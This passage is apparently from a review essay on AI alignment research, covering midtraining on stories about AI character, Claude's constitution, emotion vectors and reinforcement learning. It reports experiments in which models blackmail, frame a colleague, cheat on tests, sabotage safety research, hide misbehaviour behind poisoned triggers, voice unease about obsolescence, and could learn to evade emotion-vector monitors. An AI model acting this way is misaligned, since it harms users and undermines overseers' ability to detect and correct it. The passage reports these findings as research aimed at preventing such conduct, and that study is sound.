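The benefit remained after a simple form of post-training. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has already learned to represent it. So developers can't assume that training on frightening stories always makes the finished model worse.

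Kutasov and colleagues came closest to testing Anthropic's idea about composure. They generated about 12,000 stories describing the thoughts and actions of an AI with good "mental health", which set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. When the researchers added these stories to the other documents they were training Claude on, blackmail and similar misconduct fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They aren't sure that the psychological content mattered, because any stories about kind AIs might have had the same effect. Comparing the results with those from stories about kind but anxious AIs would help settle this.

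### Whether the effect lasts

Later training can easily undo what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for a fictional trading business. They trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter rather than maximise profit. They did this during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training.

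The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the rules, and in conversation it was about as likely as before to say it preferred them to profit.

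A model trained on thousands of stories about composure might likewise still describe itself as calm after a few examples taught it to be ruthless. Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. In one version of the experiment, a model that had read about the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one that hadn't. Models that could reason first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

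OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents of Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This may be because their rewards favoured harmless behaviour, as the documents did, while the rewards in the shipping experiment didn't distinguish between following the charter and pursuing profit. If so, such documents can help a model learn from well-designed rewards, but can't be relied on to protect it when the rewards are carelessly designed.

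### Character training and Claude's constitution

Anthropic also tries to shape Claude's character directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 version also discusses what Claude is.

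In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic says it cares about Claude's "psychological security", partly because this "may bear on Claude’s integrity, judgment, and safety". The constitution also encourages Claude not to see itself as a science-fiction robot or a digital human. This advice addresses two models Claude might copy when it learns of a shutdown: the fictional computer that fights its crew and the person who fears death.

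Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a concern about a constitution that attributes a sense of self, discomfort and wellbeing to Claude. One practical risk is that text that teaches a model it has a self could also teach it that it has something to defend. Anthropic is betting that a secure character will defend itself less than an insecure one, as is often true of people.

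Making a model safer doesn't have to mean making it submissive. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling their misconduct tests. Examples in which the assistant simply behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction about values, and removed the instruction before training. The resulting answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

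The most successful instruction told the model to argue openly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. It did better than an instruction that mentioned only deference, but it also covered honesty and respect for social norms, so the permission to disagree may not explain the better result.

### A gloomier assistant

Anthropic found that post-training shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5 from intense emotion vectors towards brooding and reflective ones. The changes on neutral prompts closely matched those on distressing prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have changed the assistant's general mood, not just its reaction to difficult subjects.

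When asked before post-training how it felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it from service, the model wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation or fear of being shut down. After post-training, it wrote that if it had continuous experience, there would be "something unsettling about obsolescence". Its "brooding" vector had become more active and its "self-confident" vector less active, while its "docile" vector was highly active both times.

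This change in tone doesn't show that the model became more likely to resist a shutdown. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 before it published the new constitution, so the result doesn't test that document. But a gloomier, less self-confident assistant doesn't sound very psychologically secure.

### How rewards could teach desperation

Anthropic's researchers also looked for emotion vectors in records of Claude's reinforcement learning. Most strong activations came from role-play or from emotional text the model was reading, but some seemed to reflect the assistant's own situation. The "frustrated" vector was active when a program's controls didn't respond. "Panicked" was active when the model had to give a user new powers and found that the user didn't exist. "Hysterical" was active while it kept recounting words after declaring each answer final.

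Rewards could strengthen these reactions if the reactions help the model get a high score. As an invented example, suppose a task is impossible, but the model can pass its tests by cheating. The model stays calm in 80% of attempts and cheats in 2% of those. In the other 20%, it becomes desperate and cheats 30% of the time.

- Calm attempts that pass: 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% of all attempts
- Desperate attempts that pass: 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all attempts

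Desperate attempts make up a fifth of all attempts but 79% of the rewarded ones. Training could therefore make the model both more willing to cheat and more easily desperate. If developers instead rewarded the model for reporting that the task was impossible, calm attempts would probably earn most of the rewards.

Anthropic's steering experiments support the idea that desperation leads a model to cheat, but they didn't test whether rewarding the cheating makes the model more desperate. Researchers could find out by measuring how active the "desperate" vector is before and after training on impossible tasks.

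A model could also learn to be ruthless without anything like desperation. OpenAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about tasks that a rule made impossible. In some documents, the grader, which scores the model's work, rewarded secretly breaking the rule, and in others it rewarded honestly admitting failure. The model's honesty in later tests depended on which behavior it had learned was rewarded. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards, so a grader that rewards winning by any means could produce a ruthless agent.

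### How learned cheating spreads

MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads into general misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They then looked for misconduct in situations that had nothing to do with programming:

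- In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misbehaviour.
- In another, it worked for a trading firm that would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules. The model could invent a violation and frame a colleague.
- An automated auditor also held long conversations with the model, looking for other kinds of misconduct.

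Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The framing test is especially relevant to dominance because the model gains influence by harming a rival, but it doesn't show that the model wants influence for its own sake. The tests also measured behaviour rather than its cause inside the model.

One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating makes it act like the sort of character who cheats, and such characters do other bad things too. If that is right, changing what cheating implies about the character should help. Somebody who bluffs at poker, for example, isn't being dishonest, because the rules allow it. Developers can apply this idea through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. When Jose and Stastny tried this, their models still learned to cheat, but the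 models' other misconduct stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. In a separate replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model accepted this idea and defended it in debate. Yet once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't read the documents, with average misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of replacing it. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

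Some training that appears to remove harmful behavior may only hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

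The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write insecure code and then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original programming tasks. Inoculation prompts could also trigger misbehaviour, as could instructions with a similar form but the opposite meaning. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, and the problem was smaller when models trained on their own answers.

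An agent that learned to be ruthless in one kind of task could seem gentle in most tests. For example, if it learned ruthlessness in competitive negotiations, a test of how it responds to being shut down might not reveal it.

### Hiding emotions and monitoring them

Anthropic's researchers warn that penalising a model for panicky language could teach it to conceal the underlying pattern rather than get rid of it. They also worry that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty, much as cheating does.

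The researchers have only indirect evidence that penalising emotional language would teach a model to hide its distress. When steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat, its writing sometimes stayed composed. They mention that Soligo and colleagues have proposed a way to train models to express less distress. Measuring emotion vectors before and after such training would show whether it had removed the distress or only the words expressing it.

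Anthropic also proposes monitoring the vectors while a model works. A rise in the "desperate" or "panicked" vector could prompt somebody to check what the model is about to do. Because desperation can precede many kinds of misconduct, this could catch kinds that nobody has thought to list. Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these patterns work as emotions do in people, but monitoring only requires that the patterns predict bad behaviour.

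False alarms would be a serious problem, since the vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and is about to misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 70 of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other tasks would produce about 10,070 alarms, of which only one in 144 would be real. The alarms could still help decide which tasks get a second automated check, but there would be far too many for people to investigate by hand.

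Some vectors are also active when the model behaves well. The "angry" vector was active when Claude refused to help design features that would exploit children. Reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, so a lack of fear can also be a warning sign. An agent that calmly decided to deceive its operator might not trigger any alarm.

Developers would also have to be careful about using the monitor in training. If they penalised a model whenever its "desperate" vector rose, it might learn to misbehave without activating that vector, and the monitor would no longer detect the misbehaviour.

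### The trade-off with flattery and obedience

Making a model calmer can also make it more sycophantic. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude towards "calm", it blackmailed and cheated less, but it gave in to users' mistaken opinions more often. Steering it towards "happy" or "loving" also made it give in more often. Steering it away from these emotions reduced the flattery but made it harsher.

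In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally replied that these were probably coincidences and suggested a way to test the belief. With more "loving", it encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes "instead of fearing your gift". With less "calm", it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist at once.

Training that reduced anger in every context could make a model easier to misuse, because a model with no tendency to assert itself might also obey harmful orders. Anthropic's researchers cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which steering a model with emotions changed how often it refused. The "angry" vector is also active during refusals, though this doesn't prove that anger causes them.

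Claude's post-training suggests that the trade-off is partly avoidable. It made "spiteful" less active, but the model also became less willing to do harmful tasks and blunter with people who flattered it. Training can reward different behavior in different situations, such as firmness with a deluded user and patience with a rude one, while steering pushes the model the same way wherever researchers apply it.

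Developers can also distinguish between refusing an order and resisting control. If a manager tells an agent to delete safety records, the agent can refuse and explain why, but still let the manager switch it off. Training would have to reward both the refusal and the acceptance of shutdown. A model rewarded only for refusing might learn to resist shutdown too, and one rewarded only for accepting shutdown might learn to delete the records.
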